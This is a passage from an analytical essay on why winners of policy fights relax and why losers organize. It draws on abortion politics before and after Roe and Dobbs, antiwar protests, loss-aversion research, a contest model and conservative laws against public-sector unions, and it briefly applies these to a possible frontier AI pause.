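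The stalled reforms show that the opposition was effective before 1973, but also that it was winning. Without *Roe*, most states might have kept their bans for years, and groups that had defeated a bill would have had less to organize against. The ruling immediately put these groups on the losing side, including in states where they had just won.

The 64 percent figure is also weak evidence. Gallup did not specify how far into pregnancy a woman and her doctor should have this freedom, so people could agree and still think the Court had gone too far by protecting abortion into the sixth month. The poll also did not measure how strongly people felt, which matters a great deal when a committed minority faces a majority focused on other things.

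I think legal abortion provoked the opposition, and *Roe* then enlarged it and gave it a single national target. I would read the evidence this way with or without the later polls.

New York's experience suggests that winning in a legislature does not protect a policy from organized opposition. The state legislature passed its abortion law in 1970, and within two years opponents had persuaded it to vote for repeal. This gives little reason to think that a frontier AI pause would meet less resistance because it didn't come from a court.

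### How the losers of Dobbs have fared

The first statewide vote on abortion after *Dobbs* took place in Kansas on August 2, 2022, less than six weeks after the decision. Voters in this usually Republican state rejected, by 59 percent to 41, an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion from the state constitution. Nearly half of registered voters took part, although it was a primary election. From then until November 2026, states held 21 such votes, counting two rival measures in Nebraska as one, and the abortion-rights side won 17.

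| Election | Abortion-rights side won | Abortion-rights side lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Kansas 59% | None |
| November 2022 | Vermont 77%, California 67%, Michigan 57%, Montana 53%, Kentucky 52% | None |
| November 2023 | Ohio 57% | None |
| November 2024 | Maryland 76%, Nevada 64%, Arizona 62%, Colorado 62%, New York 62%, Montana 58%, Missouri 52% | Florida 57% (60% needed), Nebraska 49%, South Dakota 41% |
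| November 2026 | Nevada 63%, Virginia 62%, Missouri 55% | Idaho 44% |

The percentages are the share of voters who sided with abortion rights, which meant voting no in Kansas, Kentucky, Montana (2022) and Missouri (2026). Michigan's result came fifty years after its voters rejected legal abortion.

Idaho, which bans nearly all abortions, was the only state where an abortion-rights measure failed in 2026. The two sides together spent nearly $10 million (Sipraseuth, *Proposition 1 fails, keeping Idaho's abortion laws in place*, 2026). The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints opposed the measure. Proposition 1 led in early returns but lost by 12 points (The Salt Lake Tribune, *LDS Church wins one, loses one on abortion ballot measures*, 2026).

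Missouri and Nevada each voted twice, which offers a small test of whether people stop turning out once they have won. Missouri voters legalized abortion in 2024. Opponents in the legislature responded with an amendment that would have banned most abortions again and also banned transgender treatment for minors (Rosenbaum 2026, *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*). Voters rejected it by a wider margin than they had approved abortion rights in 2024. The two questions differed too much for the margin to prove that support had grown, but the winners of 2024 evidently still turned out to vote.

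Nevada is a cleaner comparison because its constitution required voters to approve the same amendment at two elections. Turnout was lower in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 presidential election, so both the yes and no votes fell. With about 98 percent of the 2026 vote counted, the yes vote was down 26 percent and the no vote 23 percent. If supporters had relaxed after their first win, the gap between those declines should have been larger.

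### Money, attention and the number of abortions

Other signs suggest that effort faded. Donations to abortion funds, charities that help patients pay for procedures and travel, surged in the summer of 2022, and many funds later reported that giving had dropped. A drop from such a peak doesn't necessarily mean demobilization, but these donors were on the losing side, which should stay mobilized according to the usual account.

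Attention to abortion has declined too. In an October 2026 Pew poll, 46 percent of voters called abortion "very important", down from 56 percent before the 2022 midterms (Salt Lake Tribune, *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins*, 2026). The figure covers voters on both sides, so it doesn't show which side lost interest. Abortion still motivated people to vote where it was on the ballot. In a KFF poll, 30 to 42 percent of voters in the four states with abortion measures called them a major reason for voting (Woods, *Voter turnout for Virginia constitutional amendments transcended partisanship*, 2026). As in the years before *Dobbs*, abortion-rights supporters seem to respond most to a specific event with a set date.

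After *Dobbs*, public opinion moved toward the losing side. Staggenborg cites polls showing that support for legal abortion grew, and that more Democrats than Republicans now treat the issue as a litmus test for candidates. *Roe*, by contrast, did little to change the overall balance of opinion in the 1970s.

The number of abortions nationwide has risen slightly since 2022, which the Salt Lake Tribune's report attributes largely to abortion pills. Pills already accounted for more than half of US abortions by 2020. The national total doesn't show the effect on women in states with bans who could not travel or get pills, for whom Dobbs changed a great deal. But the anti-abortion side won its legal fight without reducing the national count, so it still has plenty to organize for.

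### The anti-abortion side after its win

After *Roe* was overturned, members of the anti-abortion movement disagreed about what to do next. At the March for Life in January 2023, Staggenborg writes, many activists wanted state bans, while others wanted to stop women from traveling for abortions or to eliminate abortion pills. More liberal members hoped to expand support for families, and some preferred to work locally and talk to people who disagreed with them.

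After the 2026 votes, several anti-abortion leaders blamed the Republican Party. Kristan Hawkins of Students for Life complained of "weak leadership" that "refuses to fight abortion". Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council suggested that the results were a punishment for a party that had become "complacent" on moral issues. These complaints resemble the admission by NARAL's director in the 1970s that her side had relaxed, except that Hawkins and Perkins were accusing their allies.

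Leaders who have just lost an election have obvious reasons to accuse others of not trying, so these complaints don't establish that the movement has shrunk. After *Dobbs*, the movement won severe restrictions in many states, put a new ban before Missouri's voters and helped defeat the Idaho measure. It is clearly more divided than it was before 2022, but we can't tell from the election results whether it has fewer members or less money.

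### What recurs when the sides change places

Neither *Roe* nor *Dobbs* created its opposition. The losers organized hard in both cases, but they had started before the ruling, which gave them a new reason to act. Abortion-rights supporters had been marching and donating in large numbers since 2017, and Kansas legislators had scheduled their referendum well before *Dobbs*.

Abortion-rights supporters mobilized after *Dobbs* even though it returned the question to voters and legislators. This is evidence against the view that *Roe* provoked so much resistance mainly because the Court had taken the question away from them. *Dobbs* also weakens the claim that *Roe* went too far ahead of public opinion, since most Americans supported legal abortion before both rulings and the losers organized after both. Public opinion seems to have mattered more for what the losers could achieve than for whether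 they organized. The anti-abortion side could not get its amendment through Congress in the 1970s or 1980s, whereas the abortion-rights side won most of its statewide votes within months or years.

The comparison has limits, because the losers of 2022 had advantages that the losers of 1973 lacked, including the support of a major party. Congressional Republicans did not side with anti-abortion activists until the end of the 1970s. By 2022, Democrats had supported abortion rights for decades and could campaign on the issue that November.

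Supporters of abortion rights also had something concrete to defend after *Dobbs*. People who opposed abortion in 1973 lost a law they believed in, but *Roe* did not take away a service they used. *Dobbs* ended a right that Americans had relied on for 49 years, and its effects on patients were easy to see. In Ohio, the case of a 10-year-old rape victim who had to leave the state for an abortion drew wide publicity before the 2023 referendum. Campaigners there visited 200,000 homes and made more than 700,000 phone calls. Experiments on public backlash, covered in a later section, help separate the effect of losing something people already had from that of losing a policy dispute.

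The other advantage was that supporters of abortion rights in many states could collect signatures and put the question directly to voters after *Dobbs*, whereas *Roe*'s opponents had spent a decade seeking an amendment to the US Constitution. Supporters are running out of states where they can do this, because Texas, Tennessee, Alabama and several other states with strict bans do not let citizens propose ballot measures. Changing the law there will require enough sympathetic legislators and judges, which took the anti-abortion side decades to get. Staggenborg doubts that the abortion-rights movement can keep its supporters mobilized for that long.

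## Why winners relax

Supporters of a policy benefit from it whether or not they helped win it. After 1973, a woman who had never given to the abortion-rights movement had the same legal right as its most generous donor. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of political groups on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A $50 gift barely changes a campaign's chance of success, and the donor would benefit from that success anyway, so a self-interested supporter keeps the money and hopes others will pay. If most supporters reason this way, a large group can share a strong interest and still raise very little to pursue it. Olson thought groups survived largely by offering members something outsiders could not have, such as insurance or a journal.

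Free riding alone can't explain why effort falls after a win, because supporters are just as tempted to free ride before one. Effort probably also falls because supporters think the policy is in less danger once it is in place.

### Threat as a reason to join

Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, argued that people join groups for political reasons mostly when they fear losing something. He drew on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size and will take risks to avoid it. Joining a group is a risk because a member's dues are wasted if too few others join. A farmer who might lose a $1,000 subsidy should therefore be more willing to pay dues than one who might gain a $1,000 subsidy.

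Winners were pursuing a gain before the victory, and now they have something to lose, so they should fight harder. But they will do so only if they notice a threat.

Hansen tested the theory on membership changes over time in the Farm Bureau (a farmers' lobby), the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders (a trade association). The changes fitted the prediction that political benefits attract more members in threatening times. But the evidence for the threat effect is indirect. According to Wikisum's *Hansen*, a set of graduate students' notes, Hansen inferred it from the finding that subsidies were associated with more people joining when incomes were low. People on low incomes may value a subsidy more even when nobody is threatening it, and membership totals don't show why individuals joined.

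An experiment gives more direct evidence of individual motives. In the late 1990s, Miller and Krosnick (2004, *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*) wrote three versions of a fundraising letter for NARAL's Ohio branch and sent one, chosen at random, to each of 9,000 women who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members. The basic letter described the group's work. The "threat" letter added that powerful members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion, and the "opportunity" letter that powerful members were trying to remove restrictions. Every letter asked for a donation and a signed postcard that NARAL would deliver to President Clinton.

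| Letter | Delivered | Donations | Postcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,589 | 6 | 28 |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 | 23 |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 | 39 |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not. But the threat letter drew 11 gifts and the opportunity letter drew 10, which is no evidence that threats work better than opportunities. The threat letter's advantage over the basic letter passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. Miller and Krosnick's earlier research with colleagues on the environment and gun control also favored threat, so the idea doesn't depend on this mailing, but the mailing adds little support to it. The postcards suggest that good news can also get people to act when acting is free.

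Miller and Krosnick also caution that supporters may stop believing urgent warnings if a group keeps sending them after a win. They suggest that threats may work well for recruiting members but poorly for keeping them, though they did not test this.

### How supporters misjudge the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how a reasonable person can relax too much. Suppose a supporter values a policy at 100 and, during the campaign, sees a 30 percent risk of losing it. The expected loss is 30 percent of 100, or 30. After the win, the supporter thinks the risk has fallen to 2 percent, so the expected loss falls to 2. The supporter cares about the policy as much as before, but the worry that prompted a donation is now one-fifteenth as large.

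If the risk really is 2 percent, giving less makes sense. But suppose opponents are recruiting candidates and drafting bills in a dozen states, few people elsewhere have noticed, and the real risk is 20 percent. The expected loss is then 20 rather than the 2 the supporter is acting on. Because the supporter is underestimating the risk, a list of the bills might help, while an appeal to care more about the policy would not correct the error.

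Even an accurate estimate of risk can mislead if it covers only one year. A policy that faces a 2 percent risk every year has about a 30 percent chance of falling within 18 years, the same level of risk that alarmed the supporter during the campaign. Over the 49 years that *Roe* lasted, the chance would be about 63 percent.

The risk may also be low only because supporters are paying for the lawyers and lobbyists who keep it low. If they all treat 2 percent as fixed and stop giving, the risk will rise. A supporter who understands this still faces Olson's problem, because one person's gift won't stop the rise.

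Differences in perceived risk would also explain why abortion-rights supporters mobilized over *Webster* but not over state restrictions, since a new rule for clinics in another state is easy to miss.

### Other reasons to leave

A win also removes the goal that held a coalition together. Its members now have to choose another, and some will dislike the choice. The anti-abortion movement had this trouble after *Dobbs*. So did the Anti-Saloon League, the lobby behind national Prohibition, whose leaders quarreled over whether to prioritize enforcement or education. Members who leave at this point may support the original policy as strongly as ever.

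Funders and volunteers have other causes to think about, as NARAL's state members did after 1973. Moving on can be sensible, since a donor who wants to do the most good should give where the need seems greatest. Groups that serve immigrants have felt the effect. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used tax records to show that donations to groups offering immigrants legal aid rose between 2016 and 2019, under President Trump, according to *Nonprofits and Public Support*. Huy Tran, who runs an immigrant nonprofit in San Jose, said in an article on ArcaMax that many such groups then had to fight to keep their funding under President Biden. Without Trump, Tran said, it was easier for people to say "we don't need to put money here."

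Finally, supporters may assume that the state will now defend the policy. People tend to make less effort when they believe others are working toward the same goal, which psychologists call "social loafing". Because a government has its own lawyers, inspectors and police, supporters may feel they can safely do less. The assumption fails when officials who dislike the policy take office, or when the agency in charge of it loses its budget. By then, the groups that could have objected may have laid off their staff.

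These causes are hard to tell apart because each produces the same drop in money and attendance. Looking at a movement whose supporters left before they got the policy they wanted can help separate the causes.

### The antiwar movement under a friendly party

The US movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shrank as the Democrats gained power. They took Congress in November 2006, and Barack Obama won the presidency two years later. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, studied the decline with 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009. Most of the protests were in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The surveys covered each demonstrator's party, the organizations they belonged to, their reasons for coming and their past political activity. Heaney and Rojas also interviewed movement leaders and observed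 events.

The largest antiwar protest Heaney and Rojas counted, on January 27, 2007, drew more than 100,000 people. By October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds, even though Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. Heaney said in *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011) that this should have made the movement furious. Econlib (2011) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the share of protesters who called themselves Democrats fell over the period from about half to roughly 20 percent. Heaney and Rojas conclude that many Democrats had been protesting against a Republican government as much as against the wars, and that they left once their own party had won.

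The Democrats' departure can't directly account for most of the fall. If they had all left and everyone else had kept coming, a crowd of 100,000 would have shrunk to about 50,000. It shrank to hundreds, so nearly all the non-Democrats stopped coming too. Heaney and Rojas's explanation is that losing the Democrats broke up the broad coalitions and left smaller, more radical ones in their place. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a similar split between the movement and pro-Democratic organizations such as MoveOn. Big marches need money and buses, which a coalition may no longer be able to provide after losing its largest partners.

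That is plausible, but other things also changed. In late 2008 the US government agreed to withdraw its troops from Iraq by the end of 2011, so some protesters could reasonably have felt they had won something on policy. The financial crisis gave people a more immediate worry and left donors with less money. Because the researchers surveyed people at protests, they could not ask those who had stopped coming why.

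The timing supports their account. In a later book, quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, Heaney and Rojas report that after the 2006 elections, movement leaders stopped organizing lobbying days, just when Congress was most likely to listen. That was two years before the Iraq agreement and the worst of the financial crisis. The escalation in Afghanistan also makes it hard to believe that protesters were simply responding to better policy.

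More recent research suggests that party loyalty drives other protests too. Using national surveys from 2014 to 2022, Warner, of the University of Connecticut, found that hostility toward Republicans predicted who joined climate protests better than concern about climate change did, according to ScienceBlog's *People Protest Not Just for Causes but to Oppose the Other Side*. A movement that recruits heavily from one party may therefore demobilize when that party takes office, even if the policy it won is still at risk. It may also stay mobilized after a policy win if the other party is in power.

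### Donations after elections

Fundraising records can help test whether winners give less, although most of the recent research concerns elections. In *Was the 'Trump Bump' a One-Time Phenomenon for Charities?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019), Michael Conklin and Renee Foshee used the tax filings of 37 large liberal and conservative nonprofits to compare contributions in each presidential election year with those of the year before.

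| Election | Groups on the winning side | Groups on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 (Bush) | +4.3% | +40.5% |
| 2008 (Obama) | −11% | +23% |
| 2012 (Obama) | +4% | +12% |
| 2016 (Trump) | −9% | +155% |

On average, contributions rose by 57.55 percent on the losing side and fell by 2.9 percent on the winning side. Without 2016, the losing side's average increase would be about 25 percent. The winners' groups raised more money in two of the four years, so the growing gap came mostly from the losers giving more.

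The study probably understates the effect of election results, because about ten months of each election year came before the result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received about 120,000 gifts in the week after Trump's victory in 2016 and only 354 in the week after Obama's re-election in 2012. But 354 may have been a normal number for a week, so it doesn't establish that supporters had relaxed.

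Giving can also fade while a threat continues. The ACLU raised $300 million in the fiscal year that included Trump's election and $230 million in the next, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years Later, Fundraising's Trump Bump May Have Stopped Growing*. Trump was still president, and the ACLU was fighting his administration in court. Some of the drop probably came from donors returning to their usual habits after a peak.

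### Wins that create their own defenders

Some policies strengthen their own supporters. This is a form of policy feedback, the effect of an adopted policy on later politics, and its best-known example is Social Security, the US public pension program. In the 1950s, when benefits were small and many retirees received nothing, older Americans took less part in politics than younger ones. By the early 1980s, they voted, donated to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did. Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), gives three reasons. The pension gave older people the income and free time to take part in politics, gave them a personal stake in what the government did, and made them an identifiable group that parties and organizations such as AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, could recruit.

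Older people might have become more active anyway as they grew healthier and better educated. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) provides stronger evidence by comparing rich and poor pensioners. Richer Americans are usually more active in politics. But the poorest two-fifths of older people got more than 80 percent of their income from Social Security, compared with 18 percent for the richest fifth, so poorer people had more reason to defend it. In a 1990 survey, poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to have contacted an official to complain about their payments. Only 235 older people were asked about this, and few had complained, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

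These defenders could also win. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for early retirees and delaying inflation adjustments. Older people flooded Congress with letters, and the plans soon failed. Two decades later, they fought President George W. Bush's attempt to partly privatize the program. In both cases they reacted to a threat, as Hansen's theory predicts. Pensioners had an advantage over most winners because they could easily see what a cut would cost them, and AARP could alert those who missed it.

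People who benefit from a policy do not always mobilize to defend it. In *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of a book on Social Security, Campbell contrasts pensioners with welfare recipients. Welfare recipients also depend on the government, but they have to answer a caseworker's probing questions to get small payments. They take part in politics even less than their incomes would predict, and Congress has found their benefits easier to cut than pensioners'.

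Galvin and Thurston (2020) argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that most policies don't generate their own support. People often don't know that they are receiving a benefit or where it comes from. In its first year, the 2009 economic stimulus paid for 22,000 miles of road improvements but only 230 miles of new roads. A year after it passed, almost two-thirds of Americans told Pew that it had not created jobs. In counties where more people gained insurance, the Affordable Care Act raised voter registration and turnout by up to three percentage points in 2014, but the increase had disappeared by 2016. Galvin and Thurston credit the law's survival mainly to hospitals, insurers and other health care providers, which had come to depend on it.

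Wins are therefore most likely to have such defenders when they pay identifiable people regularly and visibly, as pensions and farm subsidies do, or when organized businesses and professions have built their work around them. The second kind can last without much public attention. For example, charities have protected the US tax deduction for donations since 1917, although few voters think about it.

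A policy that prevents harm usually lacks both kinds of defender. If a safety rule stops a factory explosion, the people it saved don't know it saved them, while the factory's owner can see what the rule cost. *Roe* was somewhere in between. Clinics depended on it, and millions of women used the right it protected, but most of those women rarely needed it and many preferred not to talk about it.

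A frontier AI pause would be a mostly preventive policy. If it averted a disaster, nobody could point to the people it had saved, and some would take the absence of a disaster as proof that the pause was unnecessary. The pause might still create a few defenders with a direct stake, such as auditors, firms that test models for safety and the staff of a new regulator. Workers could be a much larger group of defenders, but only if they believed the pause was protecting their jobs and had a union or another organization to speak for them.

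## Why losers organize, and when they do not

The losing side also has a free-rider problem, since its supporters can leave the work to others, and many have just given money to a campaign that failed. If Hansen is right that people join groups mainly to avoid losses, some of them will give again because the other side's win has taken something from them. How much this adds to their motivation depends on how much more people mind a loss than they value an equal gain.

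### How much worse a loss feels

Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $12 on heads and cost them $12 on tails. They accept only if the possible gain is well above the possible loss. Psychologists call this loss aversion and describe its strength with a coefficient, λ (lambda), the weight a person gives to a loss relative to a gain of the same size. At λ = 2, a person needs a possible gain of $24 to risk losing $12.

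Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 in 1992. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two smaller reviews with lower results of 1.31 for financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for shoppers' brand choices. Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find a strong effect. Correcting for this lowers the 2024 average to about 1.74, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion*.

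People differ widely around these averages. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin toss that would win them $10 or cost them $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60 percent took it, compared with only 28 percent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected just 30 percent of the general public to accept. After more detailed tests, the researchers concluded that about half of Americans are "loss tolerant", meaning they weigh losses less than gains. Most of the earlier evidence came from laboratory studies, often of students.

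This weakens the claim that everyone on a losing side feels the defeat twice as strongly as the winners feel the victory. That matters less for explaining who organizes, since a movement can grow very large by recruiting one opponent in fifty, and those few may be more loss averse than most people. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people who did well on cognitive tests, and people who are active in politics tend to be better educated. But nobody in these studies was losing a cause they believed in, so a λ of about 2 for small bets may be far too high or too low for abortion or gun control.

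### The old rule and the new one

People feel a loss only relative to a reference point, the situation they treat as normal. The predictions of any model based on this idea depend on where that point lies as well as on how people weigh gains and losses (Sprenger 2026). On the day after a landmark win, both sides probably still compare the world with the old rule, so the losers feel a loss and the winners feel a gain. If a court struck down the new rule the next week, the winners would return to a situation they were used to.

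Over time people start to measure gains and losses from their new situation. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007) tested how far this goes in *Reference point adaptation*. They told people about a past change in a stock's price and asked what price today would affect them as much. Suppose someone buys a stock at $30, watches it reach $36 and says it would now have to reach $40 to bring the same pleasure. The earlier rise was $6, so this person's reference point must now be $34. People's reference points moved further after a gain than after a loss of the same size.

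If people adjust to policies as they do to stock prices, the winners will come to think of the new rule as theirs while the losers are still comparing it with the old one. Repealing the rule will then feel like a loss to the winners, who should mobilize once they can see the threat. Abortion-rights supporters did roughly this around *Webster*. Republicans' attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act also produced a backlash, according to *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), a Trending Globally podcast interview with Patashnik.

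Loss aversion better explains the surge of opposition just after a defeat than a campaign that lasts for decades. It predicts that opposition will eventually fade, because losers adapt too, if more slowly, and younger people never lived under the old rule. But opposition to *Roe* persisted, even though by 2022 most Americans were too young to remember abortion law before 1973. So were many of the activists, including Kristan Hawkins of Students for Life. These activists had learned from churches, families and existing organizations that abortion was wrong.

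### What a stronger motive does to a contest

Economists often describe political fights with a simple model that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each side chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of success equals its share of the total. If the winners of the original fight spend W and the losers spend L, then:

Winners' chance of keeping the policy = W / (W + L)

Suppose keeping the policy is worth 1 to the winners, and ending it is worth 2 to the losers because they feel it as a loss. Each side wants the largest expected benefit after subtracting what it spends:

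- Winners: W / (W + L) − W
- Losers: 2L / (W + L) − L

Each side adds effort until one more unit would bring in only one unit of expected benefit. For the winners, this happens when L / (W + L)² = 1, and for the losers when 2W / (W + L)² = 1. Both hold only if L = 2W. Substituting 2W for L in the winners' equation gives 2W / 9W² = 1, so W = 2/9 and L = 4/9. The winners therefore keep the policy with probability 1/3.

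| Value to winners | Value to losers | Winners' effort | Losers' effort | Winners' chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the losers' stake doubles, the winners put in slightly less effort, 2/9 instead of 1/4, although they care about the policy as much as before, because each unit of effort improves their chances less against a stronger opponent. So winners might cut back a little even if they are neither complacent nor mistaken about the risk. The bottom row shows what could happen once the winners come to see the policy as theirs and also feel its removal as a loss. Their effort more than doubles, and their chances return to even.

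The model assumes that each side can afford whatever it wants to spend. Suppose instead that the losers want to spend 4/9 but have only 1/9. The winners' best choice is still to spend 2/9, and they now keep the policy with probability 2/3. The limit on the losers' budget halves the winners' risk of losing the policy, even though the losers are just as angry as before.

Delay also weakens the motivation to organize. In the model, both sides contribute and learn the result at once, whereas *Roe*'s opponents had to keep contributing for 49 years. If supporters value a result 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, a victory worth 2 today is worth about 1.1 when it is twenty years away. That cancels most of the extra motivation from loss aversion. Movements that last this long usually give members other reasons to stay, such as friendships, religious duty or smaller victories along the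 way.

The model also treats each side as one decision-maker and so ignores free riding. A million citizens who would each lose $1,000 have a combined stake of $1 billion. A company with $100 million at risk may still outspend them, because it would receive the whole benefit of its own lobbying. The model also assumes that effort is equally effective in attack and defense, while US law usually makes a statute harder to repeal than to keep. The probability of 1/3 illustrates how unequal motives can change the odds in a contest, and shouldn't be used as a forecast for any real policy.

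### Motive, means and opportunity

Patashnik expects a forceful countermobilization when opponents have a motive, means and an opportunity. They are likely to have a motive if a policy imposes costs on a region or an organized group, threatens their values, or seems to reward people they consider undeserving. They also need means, such as money, members and knowledge of how politics works. The opportunity usually comes from politicians or other groups who think they can gain by taking up the complaint.

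In the *Trending Globally* interview he applied this to the Affordable Care Act. The law taxed people who went without insurance, and its new standards led insurers to cancel some existing policies. It also cut payments to doctors and hospitals from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, many of whom feared for their own coverage. Those groups were already well organized. The Republican Party supplied the opportunity by opposing the law as a bloc, and it gained more than 60 House seats in the 2010 elections.

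Groups with the means to fight a policy can also use them to defend it, as hospitals did once they came to depend on the Affordable Care Act. Predicting what a group will do after a policy victory therefore requires knowing both how powerful it is and how the policy will affect its income a few years later.

The argument is not entirely new. SoRelle points out that it resembles the conditions for collective protest in Sidney Tarrow's 1994 book *Power in Movement*. Sociologists had also studied losing movements directly. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of the field, dates their interest to the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to earlier reforms was growing. But according to Almeida (2019), scholars who studied how movements begin paid more attention in the 1980s and 1990s to the openings that movements could exploit than to the threats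 that provoked them.

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg used both threat and opportunity to explain countermovements. They argued that a countermovement is likely to arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition. Opponents can therefore organize before a landmark win, which fits abortion politics better than the usual story that they organize in response to one. The Catholic bishops' 1967 campaign, for example, responded to the spread of state reform bills.

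The need for allies helps explain when opponents become effective. *Roe*'s opponents waited years for a major party to take up their cause, while opponents of the Affordable Care Act had one on their side before the law passed. A group that fails in Congress can also try a governor, a court or a federal agency, and Patashnik argues that being able to search for a sympathetic official in this way makes the US system especially favorable to countermobilization.

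Policymakers can try to remove the losers' motive to organize. Under Obama, Democrats proposed limiting carbon emissions with tradable permits, and opponents warned voters about higher electricity prices. The bill failed. In 2022, under Biden, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy. In his January 2024 interview, Patashnik said the law had provoked little public anger so far and credited its design. In July 2025, however, a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early. Avoiding a voter backlash was not enough to protect the law from a party that disagreed with it.

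### Losses that met little resistance

Patashnik's three conditions suggest a different reason for the quiet in each of his book's cases without a backlash.

The air traffic controllers had the strongest motive to organize. *More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz) reports that 13,000 of them walked out in an illegal strike on August 3, 1981. President Reagan ordered them back and two days later fired those who refused. The government soon withdrew their union's right to represent them, which left them without the means to fight. They also had few allies. Most of the public sided with Reagan, other airline unions kept working, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights in the air. A quarter of a million union supporters marched in Washington that September against Reagan's policies in general, but the government did not lift its ban on rehiring the strikers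 until 1993.

The savings and loan rescue cost far more and affected almost everyone. After hundreds of these lenders failed in the 1980s, the federal government repaid their insured depositors. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast 1991) cites official estimates that this would cost taxpayers more than $300 billion over ten years, or about $1,200 for each American, although the final cost was much lower. Few people could see their share because the government borrowed much of the money, and the depositors who might have led a revolt had been repaid. Neither party could easily campaign on the scandal, since the five senators accused of helping the banker Charles Keating avoid regulators included four Democrats and one Republican.

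The third case is the most surprising because many voters might consider the group involved undeserving. In 1996 Congress imposed a lifetime ban on food stamps and cash welfare for people with new drug felony convictions, but allowed states to opt out. All but one state eventually dropped or softened the ban, according to Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Accessing SNAP and TANF Benefits after a Drug Conviction*. The politicians most likely to attack such a change often supported it. PBS's *States ease access to welfare and food stamps for convicted drug felons* (2016) reported that Georgia lifted its food stamp ban that year under a Republican governor. A policy analyst quoted in Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *California and Missouri restore food stamp eligibility for persons with felony convictions* said that police in many places saw restoring benefits as a way to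 reduce reoffending. With police and Republican governors in favor, opponents had few potential allies.

These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to construct after the fact. The 2008 bank bailouts also spread their costs across all taxpayers and won votes from both parties, yet they provoked a fierce populist backlash. The recession, the foreclosures or the bankers' bonuses could explain the difference, but it would have been harder to name the decisive factor in advance.

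Choosing cases before knowing how they turned out makes for a fairer test. *To Act or Not to Act* came close to this by examining 20 US communities that faced controversial proposals for large energy projects. Opposition movements emerged in only 10. Residents' motivation seems to have depended more on local circumstances than on the project's objective danger. Residents who already live with a similar industry, or badly need the jobs, may accept a plant that people elsewhere would fight. Twenty energy disputes can't establish how often losers organize in politics generally, but they are good evidence that a threat often fails to produce an organized response, even when outsiders would expect one.

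### Laws that disarm the losers

Some policies reduce the losers' ability to respond. Patashnik's 2019 article recommends eight strategies to reformers, including undercutting the institutions their opponents rely on and dividing their opponents' interests. The best evidence that this approach works comes from conservative campaigns against public-sector unions.

These campaigns began as a countermobilization. In the 1960s and 1970s many states gave teachers and other public employees the right to bargain collectively, and their unions became powerful lobbies. In 1973 conservative politicians founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) to write model bills for state legislators, partly in response to the teachers' unions. Its proposals included bills to end the automatic deduction of union dues from paychecks and narrow what unions could bargain over. A network of state think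 tanks later promoted the bills, as did Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group with paid staff and volunteers across the country.

In *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, Hertel-Fernandez (2018) found eight states that had enacted union bills copied from ALEC with the support of at least one of these allies. He compared them with other states between 1996 and 2016, allowing for party control, unemployment and the strength of private-sector unions. After the laws passed, the share of public employees in unions fell by about five percentage points, or roughly 15 percent of its average. The state affiliates of the largest teachers' union lost revenue worth about 17 percent of the average. Neither measure had been falling just before the laws passed.

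Individual workers became less active too. National surveys ask whether people have tried to influence someone's vote, worked for a campaign, displayed a sign, given money or attended a rally. Government employees reported an average of 0.97 of these five activities. After the laws passed, the average fell by 0.31, while private-sector workers showed no consistent change. Government workers were as interested in politics as before, but they were about 12 percentage points less likely to say that a group other than a party had contacted them, so many had apparently stopped taking part because nobody asked them to.

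Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that something else could have caused both the laws and the decline. The laws also varied so much that an average across the eight may describe none of them well. Wisconsin's sharply limited collective bargaining, while Colorado's only required unions to publish their agreements. Still, the findings are more convincing because the figures were stable before the laws passed and private-sector workers showed no change.

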